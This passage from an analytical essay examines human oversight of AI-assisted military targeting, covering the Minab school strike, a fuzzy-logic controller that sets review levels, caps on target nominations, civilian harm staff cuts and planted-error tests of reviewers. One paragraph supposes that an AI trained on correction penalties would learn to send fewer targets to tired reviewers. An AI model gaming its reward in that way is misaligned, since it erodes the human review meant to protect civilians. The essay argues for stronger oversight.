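| Building on a prepared list | Weeks or years | Age limit, comparison of old and new images, separate review team |
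| Parked launcher | Minutes to hours | Second drone, search of earlier footage |
| Launcher about to fire | A minute or two | A look through the attacking drone's camera, rules set in advance |
| Incoming missile | Seconds to a minute or so | Tests done beforehand, a known fault list for IFF and radar |

In the last case, nearly all the checking has to happen before the attack. The Gettysburg's crew could not investigate each approaching jet at length, but a new watch could have learned at the start of its shift that the IFF system was unreliable.

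### Sorting targets by risk

Since targets differ so much, it makes sense to spend more human time on some than on others. Lowrance and colleagues propose allocating that time automatically with a fuzzy-logic controller, a program that applies if-then rules to categories with gradual boundaries. With an ordinary cut-off, a target scoring 79 might go to a human while one scoring 80 passes. In fuzzy logic, a score can count as partly "moderate" and partly "high".

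Their controller has two inputs, each from 0 to 100. One is the AI's confidence in its detection, and the other is the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial. In their example, the risk tolerance is 33, which counts as half "low" and half "moderate", and the AI's confidence is 66, half "moderate" and half "high". Four rules then apply at once, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Every rule gives a level of human involvement, from 0 for the minimum to 1 for the maximum. Suppose the programmer has chosen these values:

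| AI confidence | Risk tolerance | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 0.5 |
| High | Moderate | 0 |
| Moderate | Low | 1 |
| High | Low | 0.5 |

The average is 0.5. The controller assigns minimum oversight below 0.25, maximum oversight above 0.75 and moderate oversight in between, so this target gets moderate oversight. This means a person inspects the detection or the collateral damage assessment only if the AI's result misses a strict threshold. A person verifies every step under maximum oversight, while under minimum oversight AI handles everything until an officer validates and authorises the strike. Lowrance and colleagues always reserve that step for humans.

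The dial has a clear advantage if the system logs its settings, because a commander who wants to go faster has to state how much risk is acceptable, and an investigator can look this up later. It is also sensible to let a commander accept more risk when a friendly unit is about to be overrun than in a crowded city.

This controller's weakness is its reliance on the confidence score. On a road with few launchers, a score of 0.9 can be badly misleading, but the controller would treat it as high confidence and reduce human review. A database entry like the one for the school might have no detection score, and software that treated such entries as certain would assign them the least human review. The final officer would still see the target, but with little sign that nobody had checked the earlier steps.

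The design allows for more inputs, and its creators suggest adding the likelihood of collateral damage and friendly fire. The age of the evidence, the number of separate sources and the type of building would also be useful. How much these inputs help depends on whether they predict errors. Suppose 20 reviewers have a total of 480 hours to check 1,000 targets, 50 of which are wrong. If they spend 28.8 minutes on each target, they catch 25 of the errors. They could instead spend two hours on each of the 200 targets that the inputs rate riskiest, catching 80 percent of the errors there, and six minutes on each of the others, catching 20 percent. The second plan catches more errors only if more than 25 of the 50 are among those 200 targets.

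| How the reviewers divide their time | Errors among the 200 "risky" targets | Errors missed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | Does not matter | 25 |
| By a sort that predicts errors well | 35 of 50 | 19 |
| By a sort no better than chance | 10 of 50 | 34 |

Sorting targets badly is worse than not sorting them, because it takes reviewers' time away from the targets that contain most of the errors. Reviewers should therefore fully review a random sample of the "safe" group, or nobody will find out that the sorting has stopped working.

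Nobody has published a test of the controller. Its designers recommend experiments and suggest that an AI could later learn to do the sorting itself, with rewards and penalties based on whether a human had to correct the result. This could go badly wrong because tired reviewers correct fewer mistakes. The AI would then receive fewer penalties and learn to send them even less to review.

### Limits on the number of nominations

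A cap on nominations limits workload directly. Twenty reviewers who are always on duty and spend half an hour on each target can handle 960 targets a day. Keeping them below the 70 percent workload at which performance fell in the missile experiment requires a cap below 672. If one lawyer on duty must review every target and needs ten minutes for each, the cap is 144, however many analysts there are.

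Defense One (2026) cites the Minab strike as evidence that Maven moves targeting faster than people can validate the steps. One strike is weak evidence for such a general claim. Even so, a cap would make the choice explicit, because a commander who wanted 1,000 targets a day would have to assign enough reviewers or formally shorten the reviews.

No armed force seems to have announced such a cap. Foreign Policy In Focus points out that the United States doesn't even have a clear public requirement to slow down after grave civilian harm. Such a rule could halve the permitted number of nominations after a strike on the wrong target, until investigators know whether other files have the same fault. It would have been useful in March, while the strikes on Iran continued.

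Losing some targets because of slower checking may matter less than commanders fear. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites Axios reporting that by July, Admiral Cooper had told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Yet the war was still going on in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had conflated speed and scale with victory. If he is right, hitting some of the fixed sites a few days later would have made little difference to the outcome, though that doesn't apply to launchers that were about to fire.

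A cap can also backfire. Staff may combine ten buildings into one "target", or a unit may leave its most urgent nomination waiting behind routine ones. A workable cap would have to count each point of impact, let urgent cases go first and exempt defence against incoming missiles.

### A separate review team

People who prepare a strike tend to share assumptions about it. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He added that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies what the military already does. A separate team is meant to question those assumptions, ideally before seeing the recommendation.

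The United States had the beginnings of such a team in its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, which placed staff in the major commands to study civilian life in combat zones and help decision-makers avoid harm. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that in early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth offered commanders three ways to cut or abolish the programme. Nine chose the mildest option, a 65 percent cut in staff, and two rejected all three.

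Central Command wanted to keep its full staff of 16. According to a memo, cuts would make US operations less efficient because of "an increased risk of target misidentification". Commands usually defend their own staff, but this case is harder to dismiss as self-interest because Central Command was arguing that the programme helped it hit the right targets.

Hegseth made deep cuts to civilian harm reduction staff anyway. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that Central Command's staff fell from 10 people to one. The figure of 16 may include vacant posts, or the two counts may come from different dates. If the one remaining person had looked at 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift, they would have had about 29 seconds for each.

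The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supported this work, shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the center also scrapped a database of civilian harm and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The assistant may well save the remaining staff time, but its work is harder to check without the database. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

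This does not prove that the full staff would have saved the school. The center had existed only since 2023, and an advocate for it conceded to Turse that it had little time to show its value. According to Rose and Allam, the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration in August 2026. The restored team's authority would matter as well as its size. It would be a real check if it could open any file and put a target on hold, but if it could only offer advice, commanders in a rush could bypass it as they bypassed the warnings.

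### Planted errors

A headquarters can adopt all of these measures and still not know whether its reviewers catch mistakes. It could find out by having a test team put recommendations it knows are wrong into the normal queue and record how many the reviewers reject. Airport security does something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

If one recommendation in 50 is a plant, reviewers who handle 1,000 a day will see 20 plants. At half an hour each, these take up 10 of the 480 hours available each day. If reviewers catch 112 of the 140 plants they see in a week, or 80 percent, their true catch rate is probably between 73 and 86 percent.

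The result also helps a commander interpret a drop in the number of real errors that reviewers record. If they also score lower on the planted errors, they are probably missing more real ones, as the hurried reviewers did in the earlier example.

Planted errors may make reviewers more careful too, since they would encounter a mistake every day instead of once every few months. The test team should also include some known genuine targets, or a reviewer could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

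The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble real mistakes, because reviewers may spot a hospital labelled as a tank and still miss a school with an outdated entry. The most realistic planted errors are also the most dangerous, since a false target with real coordinates could end up in a real strike. The software would have to block every planted target from reaching a weapon, and that block would need testing too. Exercises such as Scarlet Dragon are a safer place to start. No armed force seems to have published results from such a test on targeting reviewers.

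### Training, staff and independent testing

Feldstein points out that software now does so much of the work of combining intelligence that a design flaw can easily cause outsized problems. Testers have to look for such flaws across many targets before the system goes into use, and repeat the tests when conditions change. Lowrance and colleagues give the example of a model trained on summer images of exposed vehicles that then has to find partly hidden ones in winter.

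They also recommend that analysts search some of the sensor data without cues from the AI. This is the only way to find targets that the AI has missed, and the analysts can add those cases to its training data. A busy headquarters will be reluctant to give analysts time for this, since most of the footage will contain no targets.

Experts have warned that the Pentagon lacks the workforce, testing facilities and evaluation processes to verify AI systems independently, according to a Royal Australian Air Force study note on the Iran campaign. Independence matters because Palantir and the Maven office, which made the changes after Minab, both have an interest in those changes succeeding. An outside team could run the old and new versions of Maven on the same target files, including some with known errors, and count what each version flags.

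Training seems to help, though the West Point results can't prove it, and few people have been trained on civilian harm. Before the cuts, the Civilian Protection Center had given basic training to 212 people from the military commands, intelligence agencies, the State Department and other bodies. Maven may have around 80,000 users. Many of them never handle a target, but the users who handle targets need to practise on files that contain mistakes and find out afterwards what they missed.

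Lewis told O'Connor that checking the result of a decision afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made it. Militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, he said, "so they don't get them". A contract for targeting software could require the supplier to record the sources, dates and model version behind every recommendation. After a strike on the wrong building, investigators could search for other targets with the same fault before anyone approved them.
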